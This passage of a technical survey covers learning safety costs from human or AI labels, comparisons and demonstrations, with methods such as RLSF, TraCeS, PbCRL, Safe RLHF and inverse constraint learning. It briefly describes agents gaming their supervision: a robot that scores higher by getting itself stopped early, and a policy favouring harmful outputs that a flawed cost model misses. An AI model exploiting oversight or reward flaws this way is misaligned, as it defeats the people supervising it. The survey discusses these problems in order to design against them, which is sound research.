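Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated benchmark tasks. A script that read the true cost supplied the labels, as in the TraCeS experiments and the robot and driving tests of PbCRL, both discussed below. In seven tasks, RLSF reached at least about 80% of the performance of PPO-Lagrangian's best run with the true cost.

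One label per run was enough for constraints on the robot's speed or on staying inside a boundary. On a task where the Point robot circles between two boundaries, the policy violated the constraint on 1.9% of steps. The reviewer would have had to watch about 890 runs.

In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles for only a few steps at a time, so a single label on a 1,000-step run gives little information about which contact mattered. RLSF instead received a label for every step. With a cost budget of 40 on Goal, the Point robot earned a return of 24.7 at a cost of 35.1, close to the best run with the true cost, which had a return of 26.2 and a cost of 34.2. This took 7,892 runs of 1,000 steps, or nearly eight million labels. Someone giving one label a second would need about 2,200 hours, although marking the unsafe stretches on a recording would be faster.

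Three driving scenarios also needed labels for individual steps, because an untrained driver was so unsafe that nearly every longer segment would have counted as unsafe. With these labels, RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost.

RLSF saves some effort by asking only about unfamiliar runs. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states share a code, and shows the reviewer a run only if it contains enough new codes. Requests become rarer as training goes on. This method worked better with about 1,950 requests than choosing runs at random or by the network's uncertainty did with 2,000.

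A learned cost can also serve more than one robot. Chirra and colleagues trained the four-legged Doggo with a cost learned from the Point robot, leaving out the inputs describing the robot's own body. On the Goal task, Doggo had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when trained with the true cost. This supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a separate cost can carry over, at least between robots doing the same task.

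### Imitating acceptable runs

Hoang and colleagues' method, SIM, trains a policy without estimating a cost. It labels runs as good if they earn a high reward and break no constraint, and as bad if they earn little reward or break a constraint. A classifier learns to distinguish the steps of bad runs from those of good runs and of the current policy. The policy then gets a higher score for steps that look less like the bad ones.

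When the cost was hidden and an oracle marked the violations, SIM produced safe policies with competitive rewards on the two Safety Gym tasks tested. It did worse in Chirra and colleagues' comparison with RLSF. On Goal, its cost was 52.8, over the budget of 40, and it earned less than half of RLSF's return. That comparison is uneven because SIM received one label per run and RLSF received one per step. The circling task is fairer because both methods received whole-run labels. SIM violated the constraint on 35% of steps there, compared with 1.9% for RLSF.

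SIM's grouping may explain part of this, because it counts a slow but perfectly safe run as bad, so the classifier mixes up poor performance with danger. The method also needs some good runs to imitate, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when the constraint is so strict that the starting policy hardly ever produces one.

### When the budget is unknown too

RLSF still needs someone to supply the budget, which Low and Kumar hide from the learner along with the cost function. The simplest approach in their setting is to estimate a cost $\hat c$ for each step and a single budget $\hat b$, and to predict

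$$P(\text{run safe}) = \sigma\Big(\hat b - \sum_t \hat c(s_t, a_t)\Big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability.

The labels cannot determine both the cost and the budget. In runs of 1,000 steps, adding 0.01 to the cost of every step and 10 to the budget leaves every prediction unchanged. This change affects training, however, because the constraint in the paper discounts the costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra costs add up to about 1 but the budget grows by 10, so the policy can incur about 9 more units of discounted cost. Policies trained with this model exceeded the true budget of 25 on seven of 12 tasks, and on one of them the average cost was 284.

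Low and Kumar's main method, TraCeS, estimates after every step how likely the run so far is to be safe. The safety credit of a step is the ratio of the new probability to the previous one:

$$\hat P^{\Delta}_t = \frac{\hat P(\text{safe up to and including step } t)}{\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t-1)}.$$

If the probability is 0.96 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.48 after three, the credits are 0.96, 1 and 0.5. Their product is 0.48, the probability for the whole run. A credit of 1 means the step made things no worse, even if the run was already unsafe. Credits cannot exceed 1, because the method assumes that later steps never undo earlier harm.

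PPO-Lagrangian then treats $-\log \hat P^{\Delta}_t$ as the cost of a step. If 90% of runs must be safe, the budget is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$. Without discounting, this budget is stricter than the requirement. Suppose nine of ten runs are certainly safe and the tenth has a 0.01 probability of being safe. The average probability is 0.901, which meets the requirement, but the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the budget. But Low and Kumar discount these costs, which makes late violations count for less, so the budget is no longer necessarily stricter than the requirement.

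How a step affects the label depends on what happened before it. With a budget of 25 and a cost of 1 per violation, a run stays acceptable through 25 violations and becomes unacceptable at the 26th. TraCeS therefore keeps a compact summary of the run so far and gives it to the policy as an extra input. In the experiments, the learned cost typically peaked just as the true total reached the budget, with smaller peaks at other violations. The first person the robot crowds may mind as much as the 26th, so the learned cost should not be treated as a measure of harm.

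TraCeS stayed within the true budget on all 12 tasks, with average costs between 11.3 and 24.7. PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost and budget, exceeded the budget on five. TraCeS usually earned somewhat less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, for instance 2,372 against 3,008 for a running cheetah. RLSF, which was given the budget, often kept costs further below it than necessary. On one circling task, its cost was 1.6 and its reward was slightly below that of TraCeS.

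The method used roughly 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task. Low and Kumar also trained the safety model beforehand on existing recordings until it was about 95% accurate. The tasks did not include Goal, Push or the similar Button task, so the results don't show whether whole-run labels are enough when the danger is a brief contact with a small obstacle.

### Comparing runs

Someone who cannot decide whether a merge was too aggressive may still find it easy to pick the more aggressive of two. The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the learned total cost of a run $\tau$, the model assumes that people judge $\tau_1$ to be safer than $\tau_2$ with probability

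$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big).$$

If two runs have learned costs of 2 and 3, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is 73%. Training adjusts the cost function until such predictions fit people's answers.

Comparisons depend only on the difference between costs, so adding 100 to the cost of every run doesn't affect them. This means comparisons alone can't show which runs are safe. Li and colleagues therefore also ask whether each run is safe, and treat the answer as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the budget. If that run has a learned cost of 0, the probability that $\tau$ is safe is $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$, and the policy must keep its average learned cost at or below 0.

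*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same technique and proves that yes-or-no answers are enough to reach a nearly optimal policy within the constraints. For an error of $\epsilon$, the leading term in the number of human answers needed grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many answers.

### The cost of rare, very bad runs

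Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model tends to underestimate average costs. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit others soon afterwards, so a few runs have very high total costs. These runs give the true distribution of costs a heavy tail, but the learned distribution tends to be symmetric.

Suppose the budget is 20, nine runs cost 15 each and a tenth costs 100. The average is 23.5, which is over budget. A model could give the nine runs a learned cost of −0.3 each and the tenth a learned cost of 2. It would rank and classify every run correctly, but the average learned cost would be −0.07, so PPO-Lagrangian would treat the policy as within the limit.

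PbCRL adds a margin $\delta$, called the dead zone, to the training loss. The probability that a run is unsafe becomes $\sigma(\hat C(\tau) - \delta)$, so an unsafe run needs a cost $\delta$ higher than before to fit its label equally well. With $\delta = 1$, the cost of the bad run in the example rises from 2 to 3, which raises the average cost to 0.03 and puts the policy over the limit.

Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe runs higher learned costs. They don't prove that these costs match the true ones, and no method could guarantee that from such labels. If the tenth run had cost 21 instead of 100, the true average would have been 15.6, well within budget, but every label and ranking would have been the same. The dead zone is in effect an assumption about how bad unsafe runs tend to be. When people can only judge whole runs, a limit on the share of unacceptable runs,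 as in TraCeS, is better supported by their judgments.

The true cost therefore depends on the size of the dead zone. On Goal, with a budget of 20, it was 28.1 without a dead zone, 18.5 with $\delta = 1$ and 16.5 with $\delta = 2$. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that reviewers report. Another term in the loss encourages the learned costs to vary more between runs, which gives the policy a clearer signal. Adding this term raised the final return on Goal from 20.7 to 23.4.

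The table gives the return and the true cost for the three navigation tasks. "Plain comparisons" is the same approach with the standard Bradley–Terry model.

| Task and budget | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain comparisons | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

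The plain model exceeded the budget on all three tasks, although its learned cost had settled close to the limit of 0. On Button, it was also more accurate than PbCRL (82% against 80%), so a designer who chose the more accurate model would have picked the one that exceeded the budget.

The experiment favours all the methods that used its recorded data, because the runs for the first stage of training came from an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which needs a cost function. A designer without a cost function would have to collect runs from some other policy, and those might contain fewer examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

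### Why RLSF did so much worse on Goal

RLSF earned 24.7 on Goal with a budget of 40 in its own paper, but 5.8 with a budget of 20 in the comparison by Li and colleagues. The smaller budget explains little of this gap, since the other methods earned about 23 or 24 with a budget of 20.

The difference in labels explains more. Chirra and colleagues labelled every step on this task, while Li and colleagues describe RLSF as learning from trajectory-level segments. Li and colleagues also limited each method to 20,000 judgments, which would cover only 20 runs if every step were labelled, compared with 7,892 runs in the original experiment.

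With coarse labels, RLSF's bias leads it to greatly overestimate cost. In the comparison, its learned cost averaged 89.5 on Goal when the true cost was 8.2. The learned cost stayed far above the budget of 20, so the constraint kept pushing the policy towards more caution long after it had become safe. Chirra and colleagues had found the same problem with longer segments on this task, with a much larger overestimate and a significant drop in performance. The result is good evidence that RLSF needs detailed labels on Goal, but weaker evidence that comparisons are better than labels in general, since PbCRL used safety labels as well.

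### Judging whole runs in recorded data

Comparisons also have a credit-assignment problem. If two steps always appear together in the clips that people compare, costs of 0 and 2 fit the answers just as well as costs of 1 and 1. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) concludes that a score learned from clips is reliable for ranking whole runs but not for judging single steps.

One method uses such a score to choose which recorded runs a policy should copy. It averages the score over all states in a run and keeps the runs whose average is above a threshold. To set the threshold, someone checks 200 randomly chosen runs and labels each by whether it went over budget. The method then uses a statistical test to look for a threshold at which at most 25% of the selected runs are unsafe. It has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that fails this standard. The guarantee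 applies to the training data and does not extend to the policy that learns from it.

The resulting policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, as many as when the researchers copied all the truly safe runs and no others. But the test could certify a selection on only four tasks. On the others, the method reported failure and fell back on a cautious selection. The comparisons also added surprisingly little, since a classifier trained on the 200 yes-or-no answers alone produced safe policies on 11 tasks.

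Haroon and Fleming also tested using the exact cost of every step. They trained a policy with more weight on low-cost steps and less on high-cost ones. For the running cheetah, this policy had a cost of 235 with a budget of 20, while the same procedure produced a safe policy when it used the learned score. The exact cost is zero until a violation occurs, whereas the learned score falls as a violation approaches. AutoCost had shown the same advantage of an early signal over a correct but late one.

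Other methods from 2026 turn similar judgments into a penalty during training. Haroon and Fleming cite PReSa, which uses segments labelled safe or unsafe, and OSIL, which learns a cost for each step from preferences between datasets. Neither offers a statistical guarantee.

### Stopping the agent

A supervisor who watches a run live can prevent harm during it, unlike one who judges it afterwards. Chirra and colleagues describe two earlier approaches that use live supervision. In the 2023 approach by Silvia Poletti and colleagues, a person ends the episode when the agent is about to do something unsafe. In the 2017 approach by William Saunders and colleagues, the person takes control and guides the agent back to safety.

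Ending the episode acts as a penalty, as it did for the legged robots that broke a limit, but only if the robot would have earned a net reward by continuing. A robot that loses a point for every minute of delay could score higher by getting itself stopped early.

Taking over creates a different problem. If the robot keeps the rewards earned while the supervisor drives, it has little reason to avoid needing rescue. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in an automatic version of the takeover. At each step, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost a cautious backup policy would still incur after the proposed action. If the sum reaches the budget, the backup takes over. For example, if the budget is 5, the cost so far is 3 and the forecast is 2.5, the backup takes over because the total is 5.5.

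The main policy trains in a learned simulation where each run ends when the backup policy takes over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the backup would have earned. The main policy therefore can't escape future losses by being stopped, and it benefits from a takeover only if it could not do better by itself. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the real system stays within its budget with high probability throughout training. But the method needs a cost signal and a backup policy that is already safe. A human supervisor can replace both, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

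Interventions are also awkward as training data. They tend to come late, as in off-road driving, and a supervisor who successfully stops a manoeuvre can't find out whether it would have caused harm. A person also can't watch everything. Ten million steps, the length of training for many of the TraCeS tasks, would take 278 hours at ten steps a second. RLSF collects feedback between rounds of training because the agent may have to act in real time, but this means nobody is there to stop the agent while it acts.

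### Safe RLHF for language models

Learned costs are most widely used in language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harm. Annotators compare responses on each and also label individual responses as safe or harmful. According to *ProSocialAlign* (2025), the cost model learns from both the comparisons and the labels, much as PbCRL's does.

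Training the language model is then the familiar constrained problem, with prompts as states and responses as actions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes training with PPO, using an adjustable Lagrange weight and a further term that keeps the model close to its original version. The cost model scores a complete response, so annotators don't have to identify which word caused the harm.

The constraint still averages over prompts, and here the cost can be negative. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) puts it between $-C^{\max}$ and $C^{\max}$. With a limit of 0, nine responses with a cost of −3 each can offset one with a cost of 20, because the average is −0.7. The robot Bolt's torque cost had the same flaw.

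Later methods have changed the constraint or the training. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs. SafeDPO turns the problem into supervised learning, which takes less computation than training a reward model, a cost model and a language model. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it generates text.

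Safe RLHF also relies on annotators to answer the two questions independently. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers it more realistic that a preference reflects an unknown mixture of aims. Someone who prefers a short refusal to a long, risky answer may care about safety or may just like short answers.

Li and colleagues tried PbCRL on the human-labelled Safe RLHF data, using a small language model (about a billion parameters). Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before this training. On harmlessness, PbCRL won 82.1% of the comparisons, Safe RLHF 76.5% and training for helpfulness alone 60.7%. PbCRL was also slightly ahead of Safe RLHF on helpfulness, at 80.7% against 79.4%. This was their only experiment that trained on human judgments, and they call it preliminary.

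### Labels from AI models

Most teams of reviewers can't produce eight million step labels, but a program can. An AI model can therefore do some of the labelling, as already happens in language-model training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small language model using the cost model released by the Safe RLHF team. The cost model scores every new response for harm, so the experiment needs no new annotators.

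However, the cost model was trained on one group of annotators' judgments of one collection of responses, and whatever they overlooked is missing from every later model trained on its scores. A new policy may also produce responses unlike any in that collection. If some of these are harmful but get a low cost and a high reward, training will favour them, as in the best-of-100 example with crouching packers.

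Li and colleagues used Gemini to judge the finished models, so their experiment doesn't test how well a policy would turn out if it were trained on Gemini's labels. A model that takes video could label a robot's recorded runs in the same way. It might recognise a blocked exit without a specific rule, and it could label single steps, which RLSF needs on tasks like Goal.

PbCRL learns costs less accurately when more of its preference labels are wrong. Li and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels and measured the distance between the learned and true cost distributions on the Goal task. The distance was 16.8 with clean labels, 36.8 when 10% were wrong and 82.8 when 30% were wrong. At 30%, PbCRL did slightly worse than the plain Bradley–Terry model.

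More labels can reduce errors that are independent. If three reviewers each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But asking an AI model three times doesn't help if it always fails to notice people who are crouching. A designer can look for such blind spots by having people relabel a sample of runs that includes some with unusually high reward, since those are the most likely to contain an unnoticed shortcut.

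## Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

A learner can infer constraints from recordings of safe behaviour by searching them for what the demonstrators avoided. For example, staff may have steered the warehouse robot by remote control for months before it drove itself, without ever stopping in front of the emergency exit, although nobody had written a rule about it. Labels and comparisons require someone to judge behaviour afterwards, whereas recordings like these already exist.

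Constraint inference builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an unknown reward from an expert's behaviour. Here the reward is known and the constraint is unknown, so researchers call the problem inverse constrained reinforcement learning or inverse constraint learning. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) states the central inference that if an action would have earned the expert more reward and the expert didn't take it, a constraint probably forbids it.

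### A shortcut that nobody takes

Suppose part of the warehouse is a grid of nine cells. The robot can move up, down or right, never enters a cell twice, and loses one point per move.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | free | free | free |
| Centre | free | free | free |
| Bottom | start | emergency exit | packing table |

Nine routes lead to the packing table. The shortest goes straight past the exit in two moves, three routes take four moves, and five take six. In every recording, the driver takes four moves, going up, along the centre row and down again.

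In the recordings, the drivers never visit the exit cell or the top row, but only their avoidance of the exit cell is informative. Driving through it would have saved two moves, so they must have had a reason not to. A route through the top row would have taken two more moves, so they had no reason to use it even if it is safe.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this kind of reasoning into probabilities. They assume that experts prefer better routes but sometimes take worse ones. If $C$ is the set of forbidden cells, an allowed route $\tau$ with total reward $r(\tau)$ has probability

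$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\text{allowed } \tau'} e^{r(\tau')},$$

and a forbidden route has probability 0. The rewards of the recorded routes don't depend on $C$, so the only way to make the recordings more probable is to shrink $Z(C)$ by forbidding routes that the drivers never took. Trying every combination of cells would take too long in a larger grid. The method therefore starts with no forbidden cells and repeatedly adds the one that raises the probability most.

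| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the recorded route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.09 |
| Exit | 4 | 0.71 |
| Exit and top middle | 1 | 1 |

The method first forbids the exit cell, which is correct, but then also forbids the top middle cell, which should be allowed. This mistake comes from the assumption about the drivers. With the exit forbidden, the formula predicts that they will take a six-move route 29% of the time, so the method treats the absence of such routes as evidence of another constraint. Drivers who know the warehouse would never take a six-move route, even if it were allowed.

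Liu and colleagues include in their account of the method a penalty $\alpha$ for each forbidden cell, which can prevent the method from forbidding the top middle cell as well as the exit. With ten recordings, forbidding the exit raises the log-likelihood by 20.6, and forbidding the top middle cell raises it by a further 3.4, so with a penalty of 10 the method forbids only the exit. With 30 recordings, the gain from forbidding the top middle cell is 10.2, which exceeds the same penalty, so the method forbids that cell too.

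Scobee and Sastry tested their algorithm on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends it to continuous systems by approximating them with a table of states, and examines the accuracy on a pendulum.

### Alternating between policy and constraint

Tables of states become impractical for a robot with many joints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood but replaces the set of forbidden cells with a neural network. The network's output $\phi(s,a)$, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that an action is safe. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the constraint.

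1. Start with a network that allows nearly everything.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
3. Compare its runs with the demonstrations. Raise $\phi$ for the actions that the demonstrators took and lower it for the actions that the policy takes.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the two sets of runs look alike.

On the grid, the first policy drives past the exit, and step 3 marks that cell as unsafe. The next policy takes four moves, as the drivers do. When the policy and the demonstrators take an action equally often, its estimate is raised and lowered by the same amount, so it stops changing. The policy has to try the tempting routes to find them, so if training takes place on the real robot, the robot will pass the exit before it learns not to.

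*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) points out another weakness, which is that the likelihood depends on the product of $\phi$ over all the steps in a run. If 999 steps each have a value of 1 and one unfamiliar step has 0.01, the product is 0.01 and the run counts as almost certainly forbidden. This can make the policy very conservative, and the product stays low even if the policy returns to safety after the unfamiliar step.

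### Several jobs, one constraint

Suppose the same drivers also carry parcels from the top left cell to the top right one. They go straight through the top middle cell, which shows that it is safe. Their trips to the packing table could not have shown this, because drivers had no reason to enter that cell on the way. Kim and colleagues therefore collect demonstrations of several jobs with different rewards and look for one constraint that fits them all.

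For a single job, they describe the problem as a game. Let $J(\pi, f)$ be the expected total of a function $f$ over a run of policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. The game is

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c).$$

For a given constraint $c$, the inner part is ordinary constrained training, with $\lambda$ as the Lagrange weight. The outer part picks the constraint under which the trained policy's cost most exceeds the expert's. The budget is the expert's own cost under $c$, so nobody has to set it by hand. If the true constraint is among the candidates, some round of training produces a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert, and whose true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks towards zero with more rounds.

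With several jobs, all policies share the cost $c$, but each has its own weight on it. A new job has no expert whose cost could serve as the budget, so Kim and colleagues set the budget to zero, assuming that the experts' true cost is at most zero on average across jobs.

Their main test was a maze that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross by ten different routes. The robot could pass through the walls but incurred a cost for doing so. A network trained on one route learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the other routes. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them, or taking the strictest value in each place, didn't work either. Training one network on all ten routes together recovered most of the real walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts' reward and safety without being trained against the true maze.

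Recovering the constraint exactly requires far more. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be recovered, up to a scale factor, from as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are combinations of state and action. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must keep each one from earning a higher reward. The nine-cell grid with three moves would need 27 such policies. They consider this goal too strong, since a robot only needs the constraint to be right where its rewards lead it. A second theorem shows that training on enough randomly drawn tasks gives good average safety on new tasks from the same source, but the number needed grows with the square of the run length.

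Concurrent work by David Lindner and colleagues does not require a known reward, because it allows only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. If all the demonstrated behaviours meet a limit on expected cost, any mixture of them does too. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only replay what the experts did and may perform very badly on a new task.

### Would a learned penalty be enough?

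The loop above trains a policy under a constraint in every round, which can take more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Qadri and colleagues, Adriana Hugessen and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for certain classes of constraint functions, single-task constraint learning reduces to inverse reinforcement learning, which is simpler to implement.

Kim and colleagues' game suggests why. If every positive multiple of a candidate constraint is also a candidate, then so is $\lambda c$. The searches for $\lambda$ and $c$ can then be combined into one search for a function to subtract from the reward, with no separate budget or weight. With several jobs they can't be combined this way, because the same constraint can need a different weight in each. Kim and colleagues say this is why plain inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled demonstrations isn't enough for their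 problem.

A learned penalty can reproduce the expert's behaviour and still be wrong when conditions change. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows this for the reverse problem, in which the constraint is known and the reward is not. In its example, an expert chooses between two actions. In the warehouse, these could be a short aisle worth 2 and a long way worth 0, with the robot allowed to take the short aisle at most 75% of the time. The robot's objective includes a bonus for randomness, so without the limit it would take the short aisle 88% of the time.

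Inverse reinforcement learning that ignores the limit attributes the observed 75% to a reward difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If the company lifts the limit, a robot trained on this reward still takes the short aisle 75% of the time instead of 88%. A method that accounts for the limit can't determine the difference either. Any value of 1.10 or more would lead to the same 75%, because the limit prevents the robot from taking the short aisle more often.

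The same example shows what can go wrong when the constraint is the unknown. With a known reward of 2, either a limit of 75% or a penalty of 0.90 on the short aisle explains the behaviour. If the short aisle becomes worth 4, the robot still uses it 75% of the time under the limit, but 96% of the time under the penalty.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour generalise the result. With the bonus for randomness and no constraints, demonstrations determine the reward except for amounts that the agent gains on entering a state and gives back on leaving it, which don't affect its choices. When a constraint limits what the expert does, the learner can also add any positive multiple of that constraint's cost to the reward without changing the expert's behaviour. A learned reward works under all small changes to the dynamics and under every budget only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. The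 designer can achieve this by restricting the form of the reward enough to rule out the alternatives.

They tested this on a grid of 36 cells by learning a reward from constrained behaviour and then removing the constraints. With a suitably restricted reward, the learner that had accounted for the constraints matched the expert's new behaviour almost exactly. For the learner that hadn't, the errors in how often it chose each action in each cell added up to 0.24, on a scale where 2 means no overlap.

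### Why the result is a reachable tube

Even perfect demonstrations don't show whether the expert was avoiding a failure or the situations that lead to it. A driver who doesn't want to hit a tree also avoids the backward reachable tube, the states from which the driver can no longer guarantee missing it. Qadri and colleagues prove that "avoid the failure set" and "avoid the tube" have the same best policies, so no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish the two constraints.

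Their main theorem shows that constraint learning recovers the tube. It assumes perfect optimisation and an expert who, because of a bonus for randomness, visits every safe state at least occasionally. The first policy in the loop has no constraint and visits every state, including unsafe ones. The best classifier for telling its states from the expert's is

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

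where $\rho$ is how often each policy visits state $s$. This is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, and the expert never enters the tube but goes everywhere else. The states with infinite cost are therefore the tube.

No real driver visits every safe state. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks relax the requirement to do so, since together they visit more states. A safe state that no demonstration visits still gets an infinite cost, like the top middle cell of the grid.

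The proof also assumes that failure is certain from anywhere inside the tube, which is true if there are no disturbances or if they are always as harmful as possible. If a gust of wind could push the car into the tree but usually doesn't, a demonstrator can drive through part of the tube unharmed, and the learned constraint will not include that part.

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem with two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. One car, the agile one, could adjust its speed and heading about twice as strongly as the other. For each car, they used policies that knew where the obstacle was to collect about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. They ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on the demonstrations and computed the true tubes separately on a fine grid.

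The learned constraints resembled the tubes, with some errors where the demonstrations were sparse. For the agile car, the tube was barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier studies often used agile systems like this one, and Qadri and colleagues say this gave the impression that the method recovers the failure set.

### Moving the constraint to another robot

A learned tube may not suit a robot that moves differently from the demonstrator. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stopped lorry at 20 m/s, a car that learns from demonstrations on wet roads will keep 40 m clear even on a dry road, where it can stop in 25 m. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a robot becomes too cautious whenever it is more agile than the demonstrator.

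They consider two cases of transfer to a less agile robot. If the demonstrator was extremely agile, its tube is nearly the same as the failure set, and the new robot can train under it without being too cautious. If the demonstrator was only moderately agile, they conclude that the new robot will again avoid states in which it could have stayed safe.

This last conclusion seems mistaken. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile robot can by definition stay outside that tube forever. The demonstrator's smaller tube lies inside it, so the robot can avoid that one too without giving up any state that is safe for it. For example, a car on a wet road that starts to brake 40 m from the lorry stops without entering the dry-road tube. The danger lies in using the dry-road tube directly as a safety filter on a wet road.

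Qadri and colleagues suggest removing the dependence on the demonstrator by learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. The states that both the wet-road and dry-road drivers avoid are the dry-road tube, so the result approaches the failure set only if at least one demonstrator is very agile. They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how the robot moves.

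### Learning from 40 human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros skip the constraint and shape the policy's value estimates directly. Their method, SafeQIL, published in February 2026, trains a network to estimate $p(s)$, the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The reward at each step is, in outline,

$$p(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-p(s)\big)\log p(s).$$

A step with a reward of 1 counts for about 0.89 in a familiar state with $p = 0.9$ and −1.97 in an unfamiliar one with $p = 0.1$. SafeQIL also discourages the estimated value of an unfamiliar state from exceeding that of a similar demonstrated one, which makes high rewards off the demonstrated paths less attractive. A robot that has strayed can still improve its score by returning to familiar states.

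A person steered the simulated robots by keyboard and recorded 40 violation-free demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table gives average reward and cost. SAC is a standard algorithm that ignores safety, and VICRL is a version of inverse constrained reinforcement learning that estimates a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | Person | SAC | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
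| Goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 |
| Circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 |
| Button | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| Push | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 |

SafeQIL cut cost by 30 to 93% compared with SAC. The paper concludes that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than methods that infer a constraint, but VICRL's average cost was lower on three of the four tasks. On Button and Push, SafeQIL lost less reward than VICRL, although both ended with negative rewards. Neither method came close to the person, who did all four tasks with zero cost.

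The cap on unfamiliar states mainly made the results more consistent. Without it, the average cost on Goal was slightly lower, at 29.0, but varied about five times as much between training runs. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost to 45.0.

When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations in steps from 40 to 320 on two tasks, nearly every method they tested performed worse. They suspect the demonstrator's style drifted between recording sessions, so the larger collections contained conflicting actions for similar situations. If so, a company with months of recordings from many drivers may need to sort them by driver or style before learning from them.

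### Generating the tempting routes in a model

Constrained inverse optimal control, a related approach from control engineering, gets more information from each demonstration. Suppose the robot gets more reward the closer it parks to the packing table, but the driver always stops it a metre away. Moving closer would still increase the reward, so a constraint must prevent the robot from going past that point. If the driver had stopped where the reward was highest, the stop would have given no evidence of a constraint.

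The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this mathematically. Leaving out the terms for the dynamics, they require at an optimum that

$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad c \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0.$$

In an optimal demonstration, the weighted gradient of the constraint must balance the gradient of the reward, and the weight can be nonzero only where the expert is exactly at the constraint's limit. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) looks for the constraints under which the demonstrations come closest to meeting these conditions. Such methods need few demonstrations, but they usually require the equations of motion and the general form of the constraint to be known.

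The counterfactual KKT method in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) removes both requirements. It generates the tempting routes in a learned model, so no robot has to drive them.

1. Train a model of the dynamics on the expert's recorded steps.
2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and change its actions at random in 64 ways. Use the model to predict where each version leads.
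3. Add up the predicted reward of each version and the estimated value of its final state. Keep the versions that beat the expert's own actions.
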